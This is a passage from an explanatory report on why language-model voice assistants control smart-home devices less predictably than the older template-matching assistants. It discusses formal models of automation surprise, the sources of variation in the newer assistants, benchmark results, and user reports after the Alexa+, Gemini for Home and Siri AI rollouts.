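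Moses and Shamo set a different minimum for what the operator must know. The operator's beliefs must be true, and the operator must always be able to recognise when the system is breaking its specification. This seems a more realistic standard for a voice assistant than requiring the user to predict everything it does, though it helps only if the user can see the result and someone has specified what counts as wrong.

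### Which mismatches matter

Bredereke and Lankenau thought that earlier researchers counted too many mismatches, because Rushby, Leveson, and Degani and Heymann all required the user's model and the machine to be equivalent. But people often know that they can't predict exactly what will happen. Someone who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and would be surprised if their own phone rang or nothing happened.

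They therefore required a match in one direction only. Let *M* be what the user expects to perceive and *R* what the user actually perceives of the machine. A trace is a sequence of events. A "failure", in this technical sense, is a trace together with a set of events that the machine may refuse to perform next. There is no automation surprise if

traces(*R*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*R*) ⊆ failures(*M*).

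The first part means that the machine never does anything the user's model rules out. The second means that it never fails to do something the model requires. A mode confusion is a violation of the same condition after both descriptions have been reduced to what matters for safety. All mode confusions are therefore automation surprises, but a surprise that doesn't affect safety isn't a mode confusion.

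One drawback is that a user can pass this test by expecting nothing in particular. If I think an assistant may carry out or refuse any request, nothing it does can contradict my model, but I can't predict it at all. Bredereke and Lankenau partly deal with this by warning that people quickly lose track when following several possible outcomes at once, and their first design recommendation is to make the machine deterministic. But their definition measures only surprise, so a device could pass because its users have given up predicting it.

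The method was tested on Rolland, a powered wheelchair whose sensors and software steered it around obstacles. The user's model was Lankenau's own, an odd choice because Lankenau had seen the source code, though this makes the results more striking. The search showed that Lankenau wrongly believed the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped. The user could in fact turn them while the chair was stationary, which can determine whether it clears a nearby obstacle.

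Writing down what the user could see exposed another problem. In a curve, the back of the chair swings outwards and may approach something behind the user's head. The chair then brakes or changes course for no reason the user can see. Bredereke and Lankenau proposed a light to show when obstacle avoidance was active. Once they had corrected Lankenau's model, a search of around 100,000 states found no further mode confusions. The proof covers only one user and holds only as long as that user forgets nothing.

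### What fails for a learned controller

All these methods assume that the machine has a finite list of states and that engineers know the transitions between them. Degani and Heymann's method also assumes that the machine responds the same way every time. A language model that runs a home departs from each of these assumptions to a different degree.

A language model has a finite number of possible inputs, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word requests, even before counting anything said earlier. By comparison, Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine. Most of the ten-word requests are gibberish, and the size alone might not make checking impossible. An aircraft can also be at a huge number of heights, but Rushby treated every height near the target as one case. That was safe because the rules were the same for all of them. Nobody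 can assume that a language model will respond the same way to "hall light on" and "turn the hall light on", so an engineer doesn't know which inputs to group together.

The transitions are a harder problem because they are fixed by the numbers inside the trained network, and engineers can't read them off as a list of rules. Wang and Pinto (2023) write in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that engineers can model machines because they design them, and that people are considerably harder to model. A machine with a learned controller is hard to model too. Engineers can still use the method on any hand-written limits placed around the controller.

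A learned controller may still be repeatable, since a trained network can be deterministic. But if the software picks at random among likely answers, the same input can produce different outcomes. Designers can represent this in a model checker, as Rushby did with the forgetful pilot, but the check will show only that a surprise is possible. That is little help with a device that gets one command in a thousand wrong, because users and designers need to know how often surprises will happen.

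### Adding probabilities and learning

Probabilistic model checking gives each transition a probability and calculates how likely the system is to reach a particular state. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, describes several studies that apply it to people. In one, researchers used logs to learn how people moved through an interactive system, then tested hypotheses about their habits. In another, researchers turned experts' estimates into human error rates to assess a pharmacy's procedures. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) used a probabilistic model of a person's choices to calculate how a robot should act around them.

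The method can also work without a list of rules. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) began with a simulated driver based on a psychological model of how people perceive and decide. Their software gave the simulation sequences of inputs, built a small set of states that explained its responses, and revised those states whenever a new test contradicted them. They then calculated a controller that would keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver did. The guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the model, which is an approximation. The researchers had designed a step that would use failures to improve the model further, but had not yet tried it in their case study.

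In these studies, the uncertainty is about the person. For a learned home assistant, someone would have to reverse the method and build the finite model by testing the machine. Hajnorouzi and colleagues mention that other researchers have extracted approximate models from one type of neural network, so this seems plausible. But checking for rare failures would take many tests. To be 95% confident that a single phrasing fails less than once in a thousand tries, a tester would need about 3,000 tries without a failure, and would have to repeat this for each new phrasing.

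Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, suggests replacing the yes-or-no mismatch with a distance between the probabilities that the person and the machine assign to each interpretation. The idea is sensible, but Wen's proposed measure, cross-entropy, is above zero even when the two agree, unless both are certain. If both assign 90% to one interpretation and 10% to another, the measured conflict is still about 0.33. A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be zero. Both measures require finding out what probabilities the user has in mind.

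### Twenty commands a day

Simple arithmetic shows how often an unreliable device will fail, even without a model of the user. If each command succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* commands is 1 − *pⁿ*. The figures below are for a household that gives 20 commands a day.

| Success per command | At least one failure in a day | At least one in a week | Average failures in a year |
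|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 76% | 73 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 13% | 7 |

A device that works correctly 99% of the time will therefore fail at least once in most weeks in this household. To bring the chance of a failure in a given week below 5%, it would need to work correctly about 99.96% of the time.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, so one command's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Real failures often come in clusters. Suppose the device works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and fails at everything on the other day. Its success rate is still 99%, but the chance of a failure on any given day is 1% instead of 18%. The chance of a failure in a week is about 7%, if bad days occur independently. The household has the same number of failures in the long run, but they fall on far fewer days.

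Failures can also cluster on a particular command, which makes them easier to learn, as with the two hall-light assistants compared earlier. If "hall light on" fails twice in a row, the user has good reason to suspect the command, because independent failures at a 1% rate would produce two failures only once in 10,000 pairs of tries. Users may learn something false from scattered failures, such as that the assistant responds better to a raised voice, much as Norman's calculator users came to press CLEAR several times.

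Some experimental evidence on learnable failures comes from outside Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line study. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a 2019 paper on the same test platform, explains that the platform's correct answers were random so that people could learn about the assistant's errors but not about the task. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people played a battle game with an AI that failed under specific conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the rule could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI.

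People did worse when the AI only tended to make certain errors. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users judged whether blood vessels in videos had stalled, with help from an AI assistant. For some, the assistant was tuned to do better on one answer than the other. Afterwards, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure that they knew what kinds of errors it made, and 62% thought it erred equally on both answers, whichever version they had used. The evidence is still limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

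One advantage of scattered failures is that repeating the command usually fixes them. If failures are independent and happen 1% of the time, a second try works 99 times out of 100, while a command that always fails will fail again. A user might reasonably prefer scattered failures for a lamp in the same room. But users have to notice the first failure before they can try again, and someone who asks an assistant to lock the front door while driving away may not notice until they get home.

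## Where variation enters between a spoken command and a device's action

An assistant that gets one command in a hundred wrong may fail at any of several points between the microphone and the lamp. The point of failure affects whether mistakes are spread across all commands or recur on the same one, and whether the user can do anything about them. An example is the command "turn off the kitchen light", given first to an older assistant and then to a newer one.

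### Matching a phrase

Both designs begin by turning speech into text. Trained models did this long before language models were used in home assistants, so the first step in the older assistants was already learned, and noise from a dishwasher could cause them to transcribe "kitchen" as "chicken".

From there, the older design works as a template matcher, which recognises set phrases and fills a few slots, such as room or time. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, described it to Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge in *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), reposted by Digitpatrox. The software looks for a keyword followed by one to three more words, such as a station after "play radio". For "turn off the kitchen light", it matches "turn off" to a pattern with one device slot and puts "kitchen light" in the slot. It looks up that name in the device registry, the home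 system's list of devices, what each can do and which values it accepts. It then sends the light the same "off" instruction every time. If no pattern fits, or the registry has no such name, the user hears an error message and nothing happens.

Riedl's description is slightly oversimplified. In *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), on the blog All Things Distributed, Amazon's chief technology officer mentions intent classification as well as explicit command patterns. Intent classification sorts a request into one of a list of known purposes, usually with software that engineers have trained. But the list was fixed, and each purpose led to an instruction that somebody had written in advance.

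### Writing a tool call

In the newer design, a language model writes the instruction. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation system, added this option in June 2024. This let users speak "without having to worry if that exact command sentence is understood", according to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024).

Amazon's fullest account of its own version, Alexa+, is a December 2025 talk, available as an automatic transcript (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). In it, Luu Tran, an engineer on the project, explained that the model first picks an "expert", Amazon's word for "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" that carry out a kind of task. (An API is a set of operations that one piece of software offers to others.) The model then picks one of the expert's operations and supplies the values it needs, such as which light and what brightness. The result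 is a tool call, a structured instruction that other software carries out. Finally, the assistant words a reply.

Tran considered choosing the expert the most difficult and important step, because a request sent to the wrong expert is hard to correct later. Errors also compound from one choice to the next.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, includes a worked example. The command is to turn on all the kitchen lights that are off and set them to 70% brightness. The kitchen has four lights, one built into a ceiling fan. The model starts with only a list of rooms and devices. It searches for lights in the kitchen, gets four device numbers, and looks up the state and available operations of each. The fan's light needs the instruction "light.turn_on" because a plain "turn_on" would not reach it, while the other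 three need "turn_on". The model then sends eight instructions, two for each light, and tells the user that the job is done, which brings the total to 14 steps.

"Turn off the kitchen light" would be harder in this kitchen, because it could mean any of the four lights. The benchmark instructs the model to ask when several interpretations are reasonable, and not to assume that the user means every light. An engineer decides once how a template matcher handles this ambiguity, but a language model may handle it differently each time.

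Riedl pointed out that when a model writes the call, that is "another place where it can make mistakes". In one *SMH-Bench* case, the user asked for a water heater to start heating. The model found the right heater and operation but supplied only one of the three values the operation required, so the simulator rejected the call. When models could look things up, missing values made up 40% of the errors that *SMH-Bench* categorised for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but less than 5% for GPT-5.4.

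Google was more cautious than Amazon, which put conversation and control into one assistant. At the end of 2025, Gemini for Home consisted of two systems, a tightly constrained one that controlled the home and a freer one, Gemini Live, for conversation. AllMind AI reported that Gemini Live could not take any actions, which kept Google's most variable component from controlling devices. Google's head of product for the home, Anish Kattukaran, said the long-term aim was for Gemini Live to run everything.

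### Sampling

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, *z*. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The number *T*, called the temperature, sets how much the draw favours high scores. Suppose a kitchen has a ceiling light and a counter light. The user means the ceiling light, and its score is higher by 3. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the counter light about once in 21 commands. At 0.5, it does so about once in 400. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the chance of picking the counter light.

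Riedl blamed this randomness for much of the trouble with basic commands that reviewers and users of the new assistants were reporting by then. When Amazon launched Alexa+ in February 2025, it had acknowledged that language models "often give different answers to the same questions" and said this was unacceptable for controlling devices. But an assistant without sampling will turn off the wrong light every time if the counter light has the higher score.

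According to Tran, the Alexa+ team tuned its system for reliability and speed, and found that it became "more and more robotic". The team then gave up some determinism to get the personality back. "Turn on the lights" was supposed to work every time, while "I'm bored" could lead to music one day and a chat about holidays the next. Riedl described the same trade-off, saying that a maker could remove the randomness altogether, but the assistant would be worse at telling bedtime stories.

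A designer can ease the trade-off by allowing random sampling for the spoken reply and turning it off for the tool call. It is harder to tell commands from remarks, since "It's a bit gloomy in here" could be either. Riedl said that nobody had really worked out how to train language models to recognise when precision matters.

Users may notice the effect of sampling when they repeat a command and get a different result, but they can't distinguish it from the other causes below. The maker normally sets the sampling temperature.

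### Arithmetic on a shared server

Even with sampling off, the same request can produce different outputs, because a busy server often doesn't run the same arithmetic each time. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. The response to one household's command may then depend on how many other households are sending commands at the same time.

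These tiny differences change the output only when two tokens have almost the same score, but once one token changes, everything after it can change too. A plain "turn off the kitchen light" probably produces few near ties in a home with one kitchen light, while a vague request in a room full of similar lamps might produce more. This is probably a small source of variation compared with the others, but it is the one users are least able to notice. To them it looks the same as randomness, like the two prompt-choosing systems in Dix's example. Makers can keep the order of the calculations fixed, though this usually makes the system slower.

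### Wording

With a template matcher, a phrase either worked or didn't. A language model accepts almost any phrasing, but "kill the lights in the kitchen" might turn off one light or four.

The best recent evidence on repetition and rewording comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that tested 18 models, from small fast ones to the leading models of late 2026, on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that renamed things, reordered clauses or changed the layout but required the same skill. Every model tried every question six times, with its provider's usual sampling settings.

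Kelly and colleagues used a model's six tries at each question to estimate the chance that it would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, 16 tries in all. If a model got *c* of its six tries at a question right, the estimated chance that four tries would all be right is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *n*. One wrong answer in six lowers the score for that question from 1 to 1/3. The group's score is the product of its four question scores.

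The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. The table includes one of those five and three weaker models.

| Model | One try right | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
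| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The gap between the middle two columns shows how much the answers varied from one try to the next. It is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got many questions right on some tries and wrong on others. It is less than half a point for GPT-6.2 Astra, which made nearly all its mistakes on questions that it got wrong every time. If Astra's mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time, not 92%. Randomness between tries, which Riedl stressed in 2025, had almost stopped affecting whether the best model was right, but it still accounted for about half of the shortfall across all 18 models.

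Small models scored better on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency, but a model can also score well on that measure by failing consistently. Kelly and colleagues' measure gives credit only for consistent success.

Among the top 12 models, when a group contained any failure, it was usually confined to one of the four questions. Such failures would have been hard for users to predict in this test, though they ought to be easier to learn than scattered ones. A user who had succeeded with three versions of a request would have had little reason to expect the fourth to fail. Vafa and colleagues' work suggests that people would generalize from the three successes.

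These figures probably overstate the problem for household commands. None of the questions was a home command, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. More than half of the questions included an image, and misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, a kind of error that hardly matters for voice commands. On the text-only groups of questions, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%.

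Users control wording more directly than any other source of variation. They can find a phrase that works and stick to it, as they did with the template matcher. This helps less if something else in the model's input has changed since last time.

### What came before

The user's words are only part of that input. In a 2023 description of its design, Amazon said Alexa would add "memory, context and user preferences" before the model's predictions led to any action. Such additions make follow-up requests work. In an example from Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), someone who has just said "Add milk" can continue with "Add rice".

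The same mechanism gives the assistant hidden modes. One *SMH-Bench* task consists of the words "Time to sleep". The correct response is to set an air-conditioning unit to 50% humidity, turn off its indicator light and start its sleep mode, because the user once expressed that preference. In a second task, the user has just adjusted a fan in one bedroom and says not to adjust that room but to turn on the fan in another. The model has to undo the first change as well as make the second, though the same sentence would call for only one action without the earlier turn.

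When it could look up the devices, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in *SMH-Bench*, succeeded on about 88% of the tasks that depended on earlier conversation and 86% of those that depended on memory. The position of information in the input can also matter. Tran said that models gave more weight to instructions near the end of their input, so the team had to order the input carefully.

Users can reduce the effect of recent conversation by naming the room, the device and the action in full. Long-term memory is harder to manage. Alexa+ learns preferences partly by what Amazon calls "matching common patterns" in what people do, and only occasionally asks them to confirm. *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* reports that the privacy dashboard lets people see and delete what Alexa has heard. But users can't tell from a list of past conversations which ones affected a particular response.

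### The devices in the home

With a template matcher, buying a lamp for the study doesn't affect "turn off the kitchen light" unless the two lights have confusingly similar names. With a language model, the new lamp may add a line to the device list that the model receives with every command about lights. Tran's team found that this context was necessary for some requests but harmful for others. A list of lights helped when the customer wanted a light but made the model less accurate when the customer wanted music. The model could also invent devices. In Tran's example, an assistant acts as if a home with five speakers had 67, then tries to play music on one that doesn't exist.

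*SMH-Bench* measured how models' performance changes as homes get larger. Its 1,100 tasks cover small homes with five or six devices on average, medium ones with about 35, and one large home with 135 devices in 31 rooms. A task counts as a success only if the right devices end up in the right state and nothing else changes. It tested 13 models, from Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures below are success rates when models could look up devices during a task.

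| Model | One device, small home | One device, large home | Several devices, small home | Several devices, large home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 93% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 93% | 89% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 83% | 81% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77% | 50% | 60% | 22% |

For commands to a single device, the size of the home made little difference to the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 3 of 75 such commands in small homes and 2 of 30 in the large one, which is too few to show a trend. The small Qwen model did much worse in the large home. All five models did worse there on commands for several devices, such as dimming every light above 80% brightness. This is partly because the task grows with the number of lights, so confusion from the extra devices cannot explain all of the decline. All the large-home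 tasks also used the same simulated home, whose peculiarities may have affected the results.

"Turn off the kitchen light" belongs in the first two columns, where the best model fails 4% to 7% of the time. That would still annoy a household that gives 20 commands a day. But the single-device tasks included slang, false starts and unusual requests such as renaming a sensor, so a plain command to a light should fail less often. The models that lead *Humanity's First Exam* were not among the 13 and might fail even less. The benchmark reports only success rates, so it can't show whether a failed command would have worked on a second try.

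A different problem arises when the user names a device the home doesn't have. A template matcher finds no entry in the registry and stops, but a language model may switch on a close match instead. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of *SMH-Bench*, tested 13 models on valid and invalid commands in 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. The invalid commands asked for a missing device or function, and the right response was an error code.

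Given the home's details but no examples, GPT-4o carried out 47% of valid single-device commands and correctly rejected 79% of invalid ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, rejected none of the 6,765 invalid ones. The most quoted result, GPT-4o's 0.0% on commands for several devices in which every part was invalid, overstates how badly it did. The test had only 97 such commands, and GPT-4o scored 55% on them when given credit for getting part of a command right. With four worked examples, its success rate rose to 62%, so it probably failed at first largely because the prompt hadn't shown it what form of answer the test expected.

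All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The four examples also raised GPT-4o's success on valid single-device commands from 47% to 74%, with no change to the model, the home or the command. The maker's instructions to the model, which users never see, are therefore another source of variation. More examples don't always help. Tran's team kept adding them to fix individual bugs until accuracy fell, and then had to remove many.

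Users know when they have bought a new device, so they could connect it with a change in the assistant's behaviour, but they are less likely to suspect a new lamp when the assistant starts playing music on the wrong speaker. They can also give devices distinct names and remove old ones from the app.

### Which model answers

In *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa at Amazon, described Alexa+ as "a non-deterministic system" with more than 70 models behind it. Software routes each request to a model that suits it, balancing accuracy against speed. Two phrasings of one command could therefore reach different models, and *Humanity's First Exam* shows how widely models differ even on easy questions.

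Sometimes two models work on the same request. Tran described a technique in which a small, fast model makes a first guess and the system begins to act on it while a larger, slower model works out its own answer. If the two agree, the user saves time. If they disagree, the system discards the first answer and follows the second. Tran warned that this is safe only when a wrong start does no harm or the system can undo it, since users don't want the wrong light to come on first.

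People expect a light to respond almost at once, which also limits how much a model can reason before it acts. Tran's team switched off step-by-step reasoning in the live system because it took too long. In *Humanity's First Exam*, less reasoning often meant less consistency. On the test requiring 16 correct tries, GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92% to 74% at its lowest reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 68% to 35%. Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed, so the effect depends on the model. In simulated homes, *SMH-Bench* found that turning off reasoning lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate by 7 points when it could look up the devices, and by 18 points when it had to answer in one go.

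Users can't normally see which model handled a command or how much reasoning it did. A slower reply might be a clue, but a poor internet connection could equally cause the delay.

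## What happened when Alexa and Google Assistant were replaced

Amazon, Google and Apple each rebuilt a voice assistant that people had used for years around a language model. Users of all three then reported that routine commands, such as those for lights and timers, had become slower or less dependable. Many of them also found that the new assistants could do things the old ones couldn't. Both kinds of report are common, but there are almost no measurements, so it is hard to say how much reliability people lost.

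### Who had to switch

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and, according to Consumer Reports, began slowly letting people in that March. After about a year of early access, Amazon opened it to everyone with a compatible Echo speaker in early 2026, as Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* reported. It opened to all Canadians in June, according to Quintet (2026), in *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*. By October it was free to all Prime members on speakers, tablets, the app and the web, as Hively (2026) explained in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. At least some users could still switch it off. The German reviewer in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) did so after a week.

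Google began offering Gemini for Home in autumn 2025 and let owners of its speakers decide whether to switch. Phone and watch owners had to move to Gemini before 4 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals final shutdown date for Google Assistant*. In November, Google announced that Assistant would stop working on speakers and smart displays on 2 August 2027. It promised that Gemini would be available on all devices, but Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, expected problems with some older ones. Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, described the choice as upgrading to Gemini or moving to newer hardware.

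Switching back from Gemini for Home to Assistant seems to take some effort. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) quotes one user who had planned to "set up a new home" in Google's system just to have a way back.

Apple kept its old assistant available when it released Siri AI with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026. Users had to turn Siri AI on themselves. Those who regret doing so can choose "Siri Classic" in the settings (Stinson, 2026, *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*).

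Users benefit from being able to return to the old assistant, but this makes the evidence harder to interpret. People who dislike the new assistant and switch back stop reporting on it, so later reports come increasingly from people it suits.

### The first year of complaints

Kevin Roose of The New York Times tested Alexa+ during early access and found it "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri*. For example, it ignored requests to cancel an alarm. Amazon's executives conceded there were still "edges to sand".

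In December 2025, Tuohy reported in The Verge that Alexa+ had not reliably run a coffee machine routine since the upgrade, and gave a different explanation for the failure almost every time. According to Futurism, Tuohy also could not get it to control a bathroom fan properly. Tuohy wrote that the new assistants from Amazon and Google were inconsistent at turning on lights, setting timers, reporting the weather, playing music and running routines. The older assistants nearly always turned on the lights if the user said the device's name exactly right.

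At that point, the evidence against Amazon was better than the evidence against Google. Tuohy had used Alexa+ at home but had seen Gemini for Home answer commands only in staged demonstrations, so the complaints about Google's assistant came from users' posts. A few weeks later, Gizmodo's reviewer, who had used Gemini for Home for a couple of months, reported that it took "quite a bit longer" than Assistant to process a command and performed "about the same and sometimes worse".

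The mobiFlip reviewer's complaint shows why small failures mattered so much. The reviewer had several Echo devices and had used Alexa for years to switch lights, set timers and alarms, add to a shopping list and play the radio. The old Alexa's limited understanding had often been annoying, but the reviewer had not bought it for deep conversation. "It had to work," the reviewer wrote in German, adding that Amazon had spoiled the part that did work by trying to make Alexa smarter. The review appeared in November 2026, about 20 months after the first customers got Alexa+, so Amazon had still not solved the problem for everyone.

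Tuohy reported that Amazon and Google had both acknowledged trouble getting the new assistants to perform basic tasks reliably. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Tuohy that technology companies tend to release a product fairly fast, collect data and improve it. He expected this to produce a better assistant, "at the cost of those few years of people wrestling with it".

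Google has said that simple commands must work "10 out of 10" times, which presumably means that they should never fail. Passing a test of ten commands would not show this. An assistant that succeeds 99% of the time would get through ten commands in a row about nine times out of ten, but in a busy household it would still fail at least once in most weeks. The accounts of Google's updates describe repairs but don't give success rates, so outsiders can't tell how close it has come to its standard.

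### Google's repairs in autumn 2026

In August 2026, users were still unhappy with Gemini for Home. TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reported that they criticised a new update for adding voice upgrades without fixing "missing and broken features". Google then published three sets of fixes in about a month.

The first came at the end of October, when Diaz (2026) wrote in *Gemini acting funny?* that the assistant had been having problems recently. One bug made Gemini tell people it had misunderstood commands they had never given. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* that this should now stop.

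The second set, in mid-November, made timers, alarms and broadcasts faster and improved the handling of complex commands, according to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026). Even so, Keverenge described turning off the bedroom lights and setting a timer as "recurring headaches" for Google's customers.

*Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that by 25 November, Google had finished rolling out a speed improvement for common home commands and had fixed bugs that affected follow-up commands and stopping music or video.

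Opinion seemed to improve at about the same time. Steele described a Reddit discussion started by someone who had held out against Gemini and expected it to be horrible, but found that it switched lights on and off quickly. Another user, who had moved a year earlier, said the latest update had taken their devices "from unusable to usable". One of Steele's colleagues agreed that timers and light controls were suddenly much faster. Others in the discussion still complained of mistakes and inconsistency. The day after Steele's article, Walker (2026) wrote in *Poll* that Google's customers were not pleased about losing Assistant.

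I give this change of mood some weight because the praise was for the speed of lights and timers, which Google had just worked on, and some of it came from people who had used the slower version. But the evidence comes from a forum discussion and a few journalists over a few weeks. People who first tried Gemini in November also never experienced its earlier faults, so their approval doesn't show that earlier users had changed their minds.

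Also, most of the praise was for speed, and a fast assistant can still turn on the wrong lamp. But speed does make a device easier to predict. If the hall stays dark for several seconds after a command, the user can't tell whether the command failed or is still being processed, and may repeat it.

### Apple's delay and Siri AI

Apple announced its new Siri in 2024 and delayed it in March 2025. *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes the journalist Mark Gurman's account of an internal meeting, where a manager named Walker told staff that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Walker said that Apple wanted to give users "something they can really count on" and that competitors might have launched the features "in this state or worse".

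This leaked figure is the only success rate that any of the three companies has reportedly given for its new assistant. It applied to unfinished features for more personal requests, not to switching on lamps. At that rate, a household making 20 requests a day would have four to seven fail. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had tried to join Siri's existing deterministic systems to a new language model, but reportedly had to start over.

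The version Apple released 18 months later impressed several experienced reviewers. The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on it, from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" In a follow-up, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), he reported that he had largely stopped opening apps. Jason Snell agreed in *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Six Colors, 2026) that it "really works" but is imperfect.

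Snell's main difficulty was remembering to use the new Siri after years of learning not to. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) describes a similar habit of asking Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages. The old Siri had failed predictably enough for people to learn what to avoid. This was useful until Siri was replaced, when the same habits kept them from trying things that now worked.

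Siri got worse at handling some of the requests users had kept making. In *Siri is broken*, the software developer who writes as davep (2026) describes using Siri mainly to set timers and reminders by speaking to a watch. These requests had been nearly instant, but after the update they took about 20 seconds on a good day and more often did not work at all. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called the new Siri "really capable" but found that it took several seconds to pause whatever was playing. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, saw a clear improvement overall, but found that Siri sometimes went silent after a request, often enough "to be a trend".

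podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, recorded the contrast within one person's use. Asked whether podfeet had ever donated to a particular app, Siri found the thank-you email and a completed reminder within a second or two. But on long walks, where podfeet relied on it for all sorts of everyday requests, it had become "very hit or miss". Tuohy had found something similar with Alexa+, which could act on "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" but could not be trusted to start the coffee. Vafa and colleagues' survey suggests that many people will not expect such a gap.

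Stinson collected further complaints in November, when Siri AI was still officially in beta, a test version. Some users said it failed to turn on lights or did not register commands in certain accents. One user asked it to read out what was left on a shopping list and got only part of the list. The user repeated the request many times and "it gave the same half-right response", so randomness did not cause this error.

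Nearly all of these reports concern phones and watches. Siri AI had only just reached Apple's home speakers by December 2026, through a test version of the HomePod mini 2 software (Morgan, 2026, *Apple’s HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI*). The original HomePod mini will not get it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini*). Apple's new home hub, HomeView, needed an update in November to fix three bugs, one of which made Siri fail (Chawake, 2026, *HomeView 27.2.1 update fixes Siri bugs on Apple's new smart hub*). It is too early to say how well Siri AI runs a home, but Apple's delay did not prevent complaints about lights and timers.

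### How much reliability people lost

The obvious test would be to give the old and new versions of one assistant the same few hundred commands in the same home, but no one seems to have published such a test for Alexa, Google Assistant or Siri. There also seems to be no representative survey of users before and after the change. *SMH-Bench* compared language models with each other, but not with a template matcher. Pogue tested his 125 requests only on the new Siri. Jain told Tuohy that his research had found newer assistants less reliable than older ones. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison, but Tuohy's article includes no figures from the research.

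A single reviewer is unlikely to supply the missing number. Suppose the old assistant works 99% of the time and the new one 97%, so the new one fails three times as often. At 20 commands a day, a reviewer would expect one or two failures a week from the old assistant and about four from the new one. But if failures are independent, the old assistant would still fail at least three times in about one week out of six. A tester would need roughly 760 commands on each version, or more than five weeks with each, to detect the difference reliably.

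Large changes are much easier to notice. If a watch used to set a timer at once and now usually fails to, its owner can be sure within a few days that something has gone wrong. For the same reason, Tuohy's coffee routine is good evidence of a real failure in that home. Neither case shows how many other people had the same trouble, because people whose lights come on as usual have little reason to write about it.

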